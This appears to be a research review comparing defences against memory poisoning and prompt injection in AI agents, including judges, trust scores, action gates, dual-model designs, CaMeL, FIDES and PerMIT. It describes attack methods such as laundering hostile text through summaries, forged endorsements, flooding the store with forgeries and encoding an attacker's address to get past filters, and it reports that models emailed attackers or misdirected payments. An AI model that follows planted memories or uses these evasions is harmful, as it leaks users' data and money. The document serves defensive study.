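Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because weak-signal attacks contain no suspicious pattern to find. Their results support a milder conclusion, since retraining cut CommandSans's false alarms from 45% to under 9% and raised PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks from 18% to 47%. But every filter still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

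More capable judges may do better. In Leong's tests, judges with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters never flagged the false compliance memo, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless compliance documents. But when GPT-5.1 was the agent, it saved the same memo and acted on it in every undefended run. A model can evidently flag an attack when asked about it directly and still carry it out during a task, which is a good reason to check memories in a separate call. However, these trials used only one hostile memo, and Leong did not connect the large judges to a working agent.

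Louck tried a wider range of attacks on eight somewhat older models, each of which also judged its own agent's memories. Harmful actions went ahead in 31.2% of tests without a judge and in 10.6% with one. The results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped every attack without losing any legitimate tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped every attack, but its task completion rate fell from 96% to 81%. GPT-5-chat flagged nothing.

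Making a judge stricter catches more attacks but also blocks more honest memories. Louck measured this by having a judge rate each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varying the rating at which the software blocked it. All the attacks used laundering, which hides the outside origin of hostile text, for instance by having the assistant summarise it in its own words.

| Rating at which the software blocks a memory | Legitimate actions that go ahead | Laundered attacks that succeed |
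|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

Blocking every attack also blocked every legitimate action. When all legitimate actions were allowed, 25.9% of attacks got through. Ouyang and Hou explain that this kind of attack is hard to filter because the assistant wrote the summary itself, so without a record of its sources, the summary looks the same as a harmless one.

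The judge was still useful, since lowering its threshold from 100 to 75 cut successful attacks by more than half without blocking any legitimate action. The figures are rough because they come from 81 attack tests and 27 legitimate ones on three models. Louck also designed the tests to compare judges with TMA-NM, Louck's own competing system.

Another approach is to compare memories with one another. A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, retrieves several related memories and has the model reason from each one separately. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, the software scores how far each line of reasoning departs from the others and drops the memories that produced the outliers. It saves what went wrong as a "lesson" in a second store, which the assistant consults before later actions. In the refund example, several old payment records would lead to the account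 on file and the finance email would lead to a different one, so the software would drop the email.

The comparison only works with enough independent memories. *MemForm* (2026), which tested an adapted version, had to skip the check when there was only one record. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, A-MemGuard can handle a few planted records but fails when an attacker creates a false majority by flooding the store with forgeries that agree with one another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits A-MemGuard with stopping over 95% of attacks and slowing throughput by about 15%. However, the survey describes a check made before memories are saved, so those figures may not apply to a check made at retrieval.

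Correct memories offer some protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attacked a health-records agent by trying to make it return one patient's data for another. With an empty memory, the attack worked in 62% of tests on GPT-4o-mini. With six harmless records already stored, two of them about the same patient, it worked in about 7%. The success rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three, because more of the planted records reached the prompt.

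The same team tested a trust score that combined a model's judgement with checks for dangerous code and known attack phrases. The score also relied on comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones, which a working system would not have. GPT-4o-mini gave all 23 candidate memories low scores, so the agent saved nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 82 of 151 a perfect score, and 54 of those were attacks. Filtering by score at retrieval could not have removed those attacks without also removing the harmless memories that had the same score.

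A trust score can also rate the agent that wrote a memory instead of the memory's text. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system shared by several agents. In its tests, each agent's trust score is α / (α + β), where α grows with good behaviour, such as consistent records, and β grows with bad behaviour, such as contradictory ones. Agents start with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of about 0.67, and the system stops agents that score below 0.3 from writing or deleting. After 200 operations, simulated honest agents averaged 0.945 and a hostile one scored 0.048. When another agent began adding false records after 100 operations of good behaviour, its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

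If each false record raised that agent's β by the same amount, the agent would have written about three-quarters of its false records before its score fell below 0.3. A more serious problem for a personal assistant is that the writer is usually honest. An assistant that has behaved well for months and then summarises one hostile web page would keep almost all of its trust.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, written by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, proposes a risk score for candidate memories. A memory gets 30 points for phrases such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar contact or web domain, 40 for contradicting an existing memory and 20 for a sensitive subject such as banking. The source's reputation also affects the score. If the new memory contradicts an existing one, the system also holds it until the user confirms it. The finance email in the refund example would score at least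 60, because it concerns banking and contradicts the account on file.

Faizan's demonstration code uses simpler rules, which show how easily such a score can go wrong. A memory gets 25 points for a word like "booking" or "support" and another 25 if the user has not confirmed it, and it is blocked if it reaches 50. An unconfirmed but harmless note about a hotel's booking desk would therefore be blocked, while an unconfirmed false claim that standard customers get full refunds would score 25 and pass. Faizan presents the code as a proof of concept and reports no error rates. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* raises the more general objection that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats a false memory that gets through.

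Filters also have to examine the hostile text to catch it. Two of the defences Leong tested examined only the user's message, so they missed a memo that came from the document repository. Blocking one route may not be enough. When Leong removed the tool for recalling memories, GPT-5.1 found the original memo in the repository and emailed the attacker in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong removed the repository tool as well, the attack failed in all of GPT-5.1's runs. A fault in the tool for saving memories affected these runs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the logs show where the agent got the address.

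One of Leong's own filters deletes forwarding instructions from recalled memories, along with any email address the user has not given in the current message, whether or not the memory looks malicious. On three open-weight models, this reduced successful attacks from 100% to zero while leaving the recall tool available. The filter does not cover documents, and an attacker could disguise the address, for example by encoding it. The address rule is close to a permission because it depends on what the user has supplied, not on how convincing the memory sounds.

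### Resistance in newer models

Supporters of judging memories at retrieval can reply that many of these failures involve small or old models, and that current models resist such attacks without added defences. Some of Leong's results support this. In October 2026, Leong ran the compliance-memo attack on 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without added defences. Claude Opus 4.5 never saved the memo. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes saved the attacker's address, but only as part of a security warning. Gemini 3.7 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, sometimes used the save tool but never stored the address.

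However, seven of the 29 models emailed the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Newer versions were not always safer. GPT-5 sent the email in one of ten runs, while its successor, GPT-5.1, sent it in all ten.

A model that does nothing with a stored instruction during one task may follow it during the next. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to save the rule without acting on it when the user asked only for a draft and supplied no project news. In 40 runs each, they sent almost no emails, and none to the attacker. When Leong provided the news and asked them to send the update, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-Sol in five and Haiku 4.5 in six.

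Whether GPT-5.6-Sol and Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker was closely related to how they had worded their memories. They did so in 11 of the 17 runs where they had saved the rule as a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 runs where they had saved a warning, a note to verify the rule, or nothing about the address. This is a correlation, but it suggests that doubts recorded when a memory is saved may be more useful than a generic label added later.

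GPT-5.6-Luna's resistance to attack differed greatly between two sets of tests. It never stored the attacker's address in Leong's ten runs, but in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents using the same model did what an attacker wanted in up to 71% of runs, depending on the memory system and the attacker's wording. Yang and colleagues gave the attacker less conspicuous goals. Most of the memory systems they tested also stored the hostile passage almost every time, whereas Leong's agent decided what to save. A model's refusal to save a suspicious memo gives little protection if other software saves the text anyway.

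A faulty test can also show no successful attacks. In an early version of Leong's experiment, 21 models sent nothing to the attacker in 210 runs, but the hostile memo was not in the repository. In a later version, a bug replaced the stored rule with a meaningless key name. GPT-5.1 sent emails to the attacker in none of the ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. A developer who relies on the model's judgement would need to confirm that the hostile text reaches the model, and repeat the test whenever the model, the memory system or the assistant's tasks change.

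## The view that low-trust memories may inform answers but not authorise actions

A developer can also let the model read every memory and check only the actions it attempts. The assistant can then quote the finance department's email, summarise it or ask the customer about it. If it tries to send money to the account in that email, an action gate blocks the transfer. Researchers published three designs for such a gate between May and July 2026.

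In most of the experiments described so far, the attack succeeded only if the assistant made a tool call, such as sending an email that leaked the user's data or making a small bank transfer. A completed transfer can be hard to reverse, whereas a user may notice a wrong answer or check it before relying on it. Guarding tool calls therefore prevents most of the serious harm, even if the model treats everything it reads as true.

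Checking an action is also much easier than judging a text. A payment request has separate fields for the payee and the amount, so a program can look up where an account number came from without deciding whether an email sounds genuine. An attacker can reword the email without changing its source. The check doesn't depend on the model, so a developer who switches models doesn't have to measure how easily the new one is fooled.

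The assistant can also still use everything it has read when answering. If a gate wrongly treats a genuine email as low-trust, the assistant can tell the user about it but has to ask for confirmation before acting on it. If a filter had deleted the email instead, the assistant couldn't mention it at all.

In their review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for checking every tool call when the agent makes it (complete mediation) instead of relying on broad permissions granted at the start. They treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which the assistant follows outside text as if it had the user's authority. The assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of somebody who lacks them.

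### TMA-NM and the changed bank details

When a memory is saved, TMA-NM, which Louck published in June 2026, labels it by origin to determine what it may later justify. The user's messages and results from approved tools may authorise an action, the assistant's own notes may only inform answers, and outside content may not authorise anything. Each trusted channel has to prove its identity, for instance with a signed response, so that a web page can't be mistaken for the billing system.

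One reason to give the assistant's notes less authority than the user's messages is that an agent's memory can create an authorisation that nobody gave, as Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol found in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026). This happened when a note restated a permission without authority to grant it, or when the agent failed to record a legitimate change. Once the researchers restored the exact state of the permissions, the unauthorised actions almost disappeared.

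When the model requests an action with outside effects, TMA-NM's gate runs a short procedure:

1. Read the value that matters for security, v, from the request. For a payment, v is the payee's account.
2. Collect the retrieved memories that have an untrusted label and support v. Call this set U.
3. If U is empty, allow the action.
4. If at least two independent trusted sources support v, allow the action.
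5. If the user has just authorised this exact action, use up the authorisation and allow the action.
6. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose that in April the model treats the finance email as genuine and requests a refund into the new account. The gate takes the new account number as v. The email supports that number and has been labelled untrusted since March, so U is not empty. The billing system lists a different account, so no trusted source supports the new one. Nobody has authorised the payment either, so the gate refuses the request.

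The result would be the same if the email contained the words "verified by Finance", because the gate counts sources by their labels. Louck tested forged endorsements of this kind. The attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests when a language model judged the memories, and in none with the gate.

If the model requests a refund to the account on file instead, no untrusted memory supports that account number, and the gate allows the payment at the third step. The email can stay in the prompt throughout.

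An authorisation at the fifth step covers one tool, one payee and one amount, and can be used only once. If the assistant changes the account number afterwards, the authorisation no longer matches the request. In the refund example, the company could issue the authorisation after its usual phone call confirms the new account.

The procedure does not protect against a customer who is wrong about her plan. A full refund to the account on file would pass, because the account number does not depend on any untrusted memory. The plan therefore still needs its own rule tying it to the billing system.

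### How MemLineage traces a request to its sources

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage, published in May 2026, gives memories derived from an outside source the same low trust level as that source. When the model requests a sensitive tool, a gate finds the memories that the request's parameters mention and takes the lowest trust level among them. If any of those memories came from outside content or was derived from it, the gate refuses the request in its current form.

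When the assistant handles the refund in June, it may retrieve only its own summary from April, not the email. The summary's record lists the email as a parent, so the gate still blocks a payment to the new account.

Refusing an action can leave the user's task unfinished, so MemLineage's gate can also ask the user, or remove the untrusted memories from the prompt and let the model try again. It can also replace the disputed value with one from an authorised source. In the refund example, it would replace the new account number with the one on file, let the payment proceed and log the change.

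A cruder gate would refuse every sensitive action while any outside text is in the prompt, so an assistant that reads email all day could rarely take one. Ouyang and Hou compared this gate with checking each parameter separately, using scripted tests on 13 legitimate actions, each with an attacker's value in the prompt. The cruder gate blocked all 13 actions. Checking each parameter blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still completed nine of the actions.

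### Finding the memory behind a request

Both gates avoid judging language only if the software can tell which memory supplied a value. The software can easily read the payee from a payment request, but the model has processed the text between the memory and the request, and its output doesn't reliably identify where the account number came from. In one of the main test series, Louck matched the text of requests against the text of memories, and concedes that an attacker could evade this check by disguising the value. A hostile email could spell out the account number in words. If the model converted the words into digits, a simple match would find no untrusted memory behind the payment, and the third step would allow it.

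The weakness arises partly because TMA-NM allows an action by default, unless it traces the action to an untrusted memory. A gate could instead require a trusted memory before allowing anything. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with a gate that matches the authority of a memory to the risk of the action. Outside content can support reading. Navigation needs a memory from the user's own history, and payments, password changes and other actions with outside effects need one that the user has confirmed. If several memories might have supplied a value, the gate applies the trust level of the least trusted one. No confirmed memory would support an account number reassembled from words, so the gate should block a payment to it.

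Someone also has to decide which actions are risky. Xu and colleagues assigned risk levels from the tools' names and declared side effects before running any tests. Risk is easy to misjudge, because even a seemingly harmless web search can send a customer's account number to an outside site in its query. Surapani and colleagues therefore count reading as well as writing among the calls that need authorisation.

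### TMA-NM's test results

Louck built a benchmark with tasks from twelve fields, including finance, travel and healthcare. The agents could make payments, buy things, change settings and send data. The eight models were mostly from 2025, among them GPT-5-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-chat. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the action the attacker wanted.

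| Test | Success without a defence | Success with TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks, eight models | 84% | 0 of 192 |
| Blatant, disguised and forged-endorsement attacks, eight models | 31.2% | 0 of 4,032 |
| Tasks with several tool calls, eight models | 61.7% | 0 of 128 |
| Mem0 as the memory store, six models | 50.0% | 0 of 96 |
| Four published attacks, eight models | 38.2% | 0 of 1,152 |

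In a direct attack, the agent retrieves hostile content whose outside origin has not been hidden. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded in at least 67% of runs on every model and in all runs on two of them. Trojan Hippo, a delayed email attack that Louck recreated in the benchmark, is one of the four published attacks and succeeded in 78% of undefended tests. The gate took 1.3 microseconds per decision, while asking a language model to judge a memory took about two seconds.

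A defence that refused everything would also score zero, so Louck included legitimate actions. TMA-NM allowed every one backed by enough trusted sources, as did the undefended agent. It always required confirmation for legitimate actions based only on outside content.

Louck then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded exactly as often as with no defence: 44% of the time for blatant attacks, 28% for disguised ones and 22% for those with forged endorsements. Removing the decision log changed nothing, because the log exists only for later audits. The labels provide the protection, but this result was predictable, because a gate that blocks memories labelled untrusted can't block anything if no memory has that label.

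The design guarantees the zeros in the table whenever the labels are right and the software finds the memory behind the request. The benchmark mostly supplied both conditions, so the direct-attack result confirms that the program follows its rule. The tests with several tool calls and with Mem0 are more informative, though they were also the smallest. In the first, the monitor had to track a value from one call to the next. In the second, Mem0 rewrote the stored text, but the monitor preserved the labels by keeping its own record of them.

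Louck alone wrote the defence, the benchmark and the versions of rival defences used for comparison. Each of those versions is a short rule. The one representing defences built for a single session treats all stored memories as clean, so it let through 84% of direct attacks, the same as having no defence. Two others, based on trust scores and on derivation records, stopped every direct attack, as TMA-NM did. TMA-NM's claimed advantage over these two therefore depends on the tests of laundering.

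Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with their own gate. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of synthetic cases without a defence and in none with the gate. They say this result depends on intact source labels, confirmations and risk levels. Without reliable source records, their gate still stopped the attacks, but only by refusing legitimate actions too. Missing labels can therefore make a gate unsafe or unusable, depending on whether it allows or refuses actions by default.

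### The formal claims

Louck also tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The simplified system had three memory slots and at most two sessions. Its security rule was that an untrusted memory can't cause a consequential action without support from two independent trusted sources or a fresh authorisation from the user. None of the 3,270 reachable states broke this rule. When origin labels were switched off, the checker found a sequence of steps that broke it.

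An inductive argument extends the result towards larger systems. It holds that whenever the rule is satisfied, no single step can break it, whether the step saves a memory, rewords one, raises its trust level or carries out an action. The checker confirmed this for the small system. Louck argues by hand that the number of memories and sessions makes no difference, and leaves a fully machine-checked proof to future work.

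In this model, the action step is safe by definition because the system can act only when the security rule permits it. The checker can therefore find gaps in the rules, such as a way to gain authority by rewording a memory, but it can't show whether real software assigns the right label or correctly identifies the memory behind a payment. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), a proposal for checking changes to an agent's saved state, says that TMA-NM's guarantees depend on correct origin labels and MemLineage's on keeping strong enough links between memories and their sources.

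### MemLineage's test results

Ouyang and Hou ran their main test on three simulated attacks. In the first, an attacker without a recognised signature plants a record containing a trigger phrase and a command. In the second, a false account of past experience enters through a legitimate route, so it has the assistant's valid signature. In the third, the attacker only writes an outside document, and the assistant's summary of it becomes the harmful memory.

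| Defence | Record from an unrecognised writer | False experience with a valid signature | Summary of a hostile document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The table shows that signatures alone are not enough, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed in practice. The test used attack texts fixed in advance and no language model, so each cell shows the result of a script that always ends the same way. In separate checks, Ouyang and Hou found that an attacker who hides the link between a memory and its source can get past the default settings.

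They also tried a version of the third attack on real models. In the first session, the agent summarised an outside vendor's document into memory, and in the second it retrieved only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials, GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 and GPT-5.2 in none. With MemLineage, none of the models did. With so few trials, though, the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

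Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage on tasks they had not written, using AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads while doing ordinary jobs. They combined three banking tasks with two attacker goals and ran the six pairs on GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack succeeded on only one pair without a defence, and on none with MemLineage.

Only one attack in six had succeeded, which left little for a defence to prevent. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a deliberately permissive agent that treated workflow records in tool output as trusted instructions. They also rewrote the hostile text to look like a payment command.

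| Gate's response | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Calls blocked | Calls repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remove untrusted text and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 | 0 |
| Replace the untrusted value | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 | 4 |

All three responses stopped the attacks, but with refusal the assistant completed no more of the users' tasks than it did with no defence. When the untrusted text was removed and the model retried, many calls were blocked because it kept attempting the same payment. Replacing the value worked better, but the correct payees and amounts came from the benchmark's own answers, which stood in for trusted bank records. A real assistant would need such records for every value it might have to replace. AgentDojo also has no long-term memory, so these runs tested the gate only on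 tool output within a single session.

*SAFE-Mem*, a paper by a rival team, tested both defences mostly by scoring answers, which an action gate does not change. On GPT-5.6-Terra, for instance, MemLineage reduced the share of attacks that affected answers by only a little, from 26.7% to 24.6%. One test measured actions, using the MINJA attack to plant records that make a shared health-records agent look up the wrong patient. The agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, executed code for the wrong patient on 69.0% of the victim's questions without a defence and on 88.9% with MemLineage. The gate probably failed to block these actions because the planted records came from a user, so there was no outside source for it to detect.

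With TMA-NM, the agent never executed such code. But the team's version also kept untrusted memories out of the prompt, and it removed 70.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a gate would work if it let the model read everything and checked only its actions.

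## The view that low-trust text should be kept from the model that acts

An action gate checks the values in a request, but hostile text can change what an assistant does without supplying any of those values. Suppose the finance email also claimed that the firm was closing and asked the company to cancel all its licences. The assistant could look up the licence numbers in the billing system and request the cancellations. TMA-NM's gate would allow the request because none of those numbers came from untrusted memory.

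A developer could instead keep the email away from the planning model, the language model that decides which tools to call. Because that model never reads the email, the text cannot steer its choice of tools, the order of the calls, or the values in them.

Keeping low-trust text from the model that acts also makes it easier to find the memory behind a request. If the model handles only a reference to an account number, ordinary software fetches the number with its label still attached.

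Keeping the text out also lets the assistant continue acting. Under a rule like Biba's low-water mark, a model that reads one untrusted email loses its trusted status for the rest of the session. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that hiding untrusted data from the planning model avoids this and allows more flexible rules.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two language models. One, the planning model, takes the user's request and can call tools. The other, the quarantined reader, reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes material between them.

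Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planning model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The planning model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the reader model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2. The planning model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. The planning model chooses every step without seeing the email or the summary, because names like $VAR1 are opaque references, which it can pass on without being able to read the text they stand for.

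A command hidden in the email may take over the reader, but the reader has no tools to misuse. The reader could still repeat the command in its reply, so Willison's central rule is that the planning model must never receive the reader's free text. He allows one exception, for replies that the controller can check against a fixed set of categories.

Some later defences are also called "dual-LLM" but don't follow this rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes one in which the planning model reads the reader model's summary. The reader model is prompted not to reproduce anything that looks like an instruction, so the protection depends on it following that prompt. Test results for this defence therefore don't show how well opaque references work.

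Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and worse to use. A single mistake that let untrusted text reach the planning model would waste the effort. The design also treated everything from the user as safe, so an attacker could defeat it by persuading the user to paste in hostile text.

### CaMeL and the wrong address in a correct plan

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The planning model makes a correct plan, but the reader has to extract the address. A hostile line in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant sends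 the document to the attacker.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model of two-model agents. An injection cannot add a tool call to the plan, but it can make the reader model copy private notes into a reply that the agent then sends as planned.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to fix this. The planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. Each value carries tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it.

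In the example, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes. A policy for the email tool can allow the message if the recipient is already trusted and otherwise require the user's approval. The system protects the plan with an opaque reference and uses tags to protect the values that pass through the plan.

The tags only help if each tool has the right policy. Willison reports that the DeepMind team does not claim to have solved prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and they may get tired of approving requests.

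### FIDES and replies with few options

A planning model cannot complete some tasks without learning something about the untrusted text. For example, a user may ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The next step depends on what the emails contain.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that can handle such tasks. FIDES hides data from the planning model only if reading it would lower the trust level of the model's context. In a list of emails, the model might see trusted timestamps, with variables in place of the subjects and bodies.

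For the meeting task, the planning model sends the reader a yes-or-no question about whether the emails contain a request. The software enforces the answer format with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing anything outside a set format. If the planning model receives a yes, the reader puts the event's details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

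A reply chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, whereas free text has no such limit. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight actions at most three. An attacker who controls the reader can make it give the wrong answer but cannot fit a new instruction into that answer.

FIDES builds this limit into its labels. Each label combines a trust level with a data type, and the types are ordered by how much they can carry:

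bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

Here a bool is a yes-or-no value, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is any text. A policy can then let an untrusted bool influence an action while blocking an untrusted string from doing so.

The limit applies to each reply, so the influence can add up over several replies. Ten yes-or-no answers about the same email can select any of 1,024 outcomes. Even one answer can do harm if the plan makes a payment whenever the answer is yes. The designer has to limit both the length of an answer and what the planning model may do with it.

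Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of single-session tasks that Ouyang and Hou also used. They compared it with an ordinary planner that reads everything and one that hides untrusted data and can never open it.

| Planner | Successful attacks without policy checks | Successful attacks with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
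| Never opens hidden data | 0 | 0 |

The last row is good evidence that hiding text from the planner works, because that planner stopped every attack even with no check on its actions. FIDES let some attacks through because its planning model may open a variable and read it. Policy checks then have to stop whatever the model does next.

The counts omit cases that the benchmark scored as successful but the team did not accept as real attacks. Some of these changed the wording of an answer without changing any tool calls. Even when an email is hidden from the planning model, the model that reads it can still summarize it inaccurately.

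The software also had nearly perfect labels in the test. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a developer of a real product could not know in advance. The tested version left out constrained replies because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them. The experiment therefore did not test the one-bit limit, although the limit is mathematically sound.

### Keeping text hidden between sessions

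Hiding an email from the planning model achieves little if the software later loads it into that model's prompt. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details one day and pay it the next. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, and that number can misdirect the payment even if the invoice contains no instructions.

In SPA, later planning models see only a description of each saved item, so the descriptions have to be free of the attacker's text. The planning model writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and cannot revise it. When the plan needs the saved account number, the software fetches it with its original label and checks whether the payment tool may use it. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of tests on a version of AgentDojo that Girrens and Wang extended to several requests in a row.

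*PerMIT*, which Jiang, Bai and colleagues designed, also hides untrusted memories but lets the planning model revise its plan as it works. The system trusts only what the user types and exact values that someone has confirmed. It treats all tool output, including error messages, and anything the user pastes in as untrusted. Distrusting pasted text addresses the gap Willison left open, as long as the software can tell pasting from typing. The planning model can read its own notes, but they cannot authorise a sensitive action.

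### PerMIT's seven memory operations

The planning model can use memory only through seven operations. Software outside the model carries them out and decides what it gets back.

| Operation | What it does | What the planning model receives |
|---|---|---|
| write | Saves a note by the planning model | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Looks up a stored item | The text if the item is trusted, otherwise a reference |
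| fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory for a value | A reference |
| crystallize | Has the reader summarise untrusted content and saves the summary as untrusted | A reference |
| display | Shows an item to the user | An acknowledgement |
| confirm | Requests approval of an exact value for a named tool | The decision and, after approval, access to a trusted copy |
| evict | Deletes an item belonging to the user | An acknowledgement |

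The reader model writes code to search untrusted memory piece by piece, so the store can be larger than its context window. The software accepts the result only if it has the required format and cites memories that exist.

A search returns the same kind of reference whether or not it finds anything, and so does an attempt to recall an item that does not exist. The planning model therefore cannot use the reference to determine whether a search succeeded. If it could, an attacker could influence the model by controlling which searches succeeded, even without showing it any text.

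When the planning model calls a sensitive tool, it may directly use a value that the user typed or that someone has already approved for that tool. Any other value needs approval. A reference always triggers the confirm operation, even if the value behind it matches something trusted. The approval screen shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

### A planted instruction in PerMIT

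Jiang and colleagues follow a poisoned memory through two sessions:

1. The user types her dentist's name and phone number, which the software saves as trusted.
2. The planning model searches the web for the dentist. One result contains an instruction to forward the user's saved files to an attacker. The software saves the result as untrusted and does not show it to the planning model.
3. The planning model requests a summary of the search results. The reader may copy the planted instruction into the summary, but the summary is also untrusted, and the planning model gets only a reference.
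4. In the second session, the user asks the assistant to email the dentist's number to her sister and types the sister's address.
5. The planning model asks the reader to find the number and gets another reference.
6. The planning model requests an email to the sister with that reference as the message. The software accepts the address because the user typed it, but asks for approval of the message.
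7. If the reference turns out to hold the planted instruction, the approver can reject it, and no email goes out. If it holds the phone number and the user approves, the software sends the email and saves a trusted copy of the number for later emails.

The planning model based its plan on the user's request, and the planted instruction could not change it. If the user carelessly approved the instruction at the last step, her sister would receive a strange email, but the attacker would receive nothing.

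That mistake would still do damage, because approval creates a copy that the planning model can read, and the model might follow the instruction in a later session. Sending the files to the attacker would need another approval, however, because the user approved the text as a whole and did not separately approve the address inside it.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem, Action Integrity, concerns the values that reach sensitive tools. Let T be the set of values the user has typed, and A the set of pairs of values and tools that the user has approved by the time of the call. For every argument v in a call to a sensitive tool t:

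v ∈ T or (v, t) ∈ A

This holds however long the assistant runs and whatever the planning model or the attacker does. The proof checks each operation in turn and shows that only typing and approval can authorise a value. It assumes that source labels are correct, nobody can alter stored items, approval screens show the real value, and the user means to approve that value for that tool. The last assumption may fail if a language model approves values on the user's behalf.

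The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. Both start from the same state visible to the planning model, with the same typed input, random choices and schedule, but their hidden content may differ in any way. The display transcript, DT, records all the untrusted material shown for review, including previews, along with every decision to approve or reject. Beh is the sequence of the planning model's operations, tool calls and replies. The theorem states:

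DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Suppose memory holds a genuine email from the finance department in one run and a forgery in another. If the display transcripts are identical, the planning model behaves identically in both runs. At every step, it receives a fixed acknowledgement, a reference whose name depends only on the model's earlier operations, a decision already in the transcript, or text from a trusted item. None of these can depend on a hidden difference between the two emails.

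An attacker can therefore change the planning model's behaviour only by changing something in the transcript. The software logs this transcript, so investigators have a complete record of where hostile text could have had an effect. The theorem does not prevent an attacker from winning approval with a misleading preview, but it still goes further than TMA-NM's guarantee, which does not cover the influence of untrusted memories on answers.

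Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. These checks cover runs of any length, whereas Louck's model checker covered only a very small system. But Lean checks a model of the software, and a real product may not match the model. The theorems also leave out information an attacker could convey through timing.

The team found an example of such a mismatch while testing another defence. The code for Trojan Hippo, the delayed email attack, includes a policy that should block outgoing email once the assistant has read anything untrusted. With GLM-5 as the model, 10% of attacks still succeeded on two types of memory. The search tool recorded the untrusted reading in one place, but the email tool checked another.

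### Attack results on Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo with four models. They placed the hostile email in untrusted memory and let the assistant handle a later request. They also had the reader look up an email address and tried to pass the result to the email tool, so the outcome did not depend only on whether the planning model chose to send a message.

| Configuration | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
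|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes, no defence | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0, no defence | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
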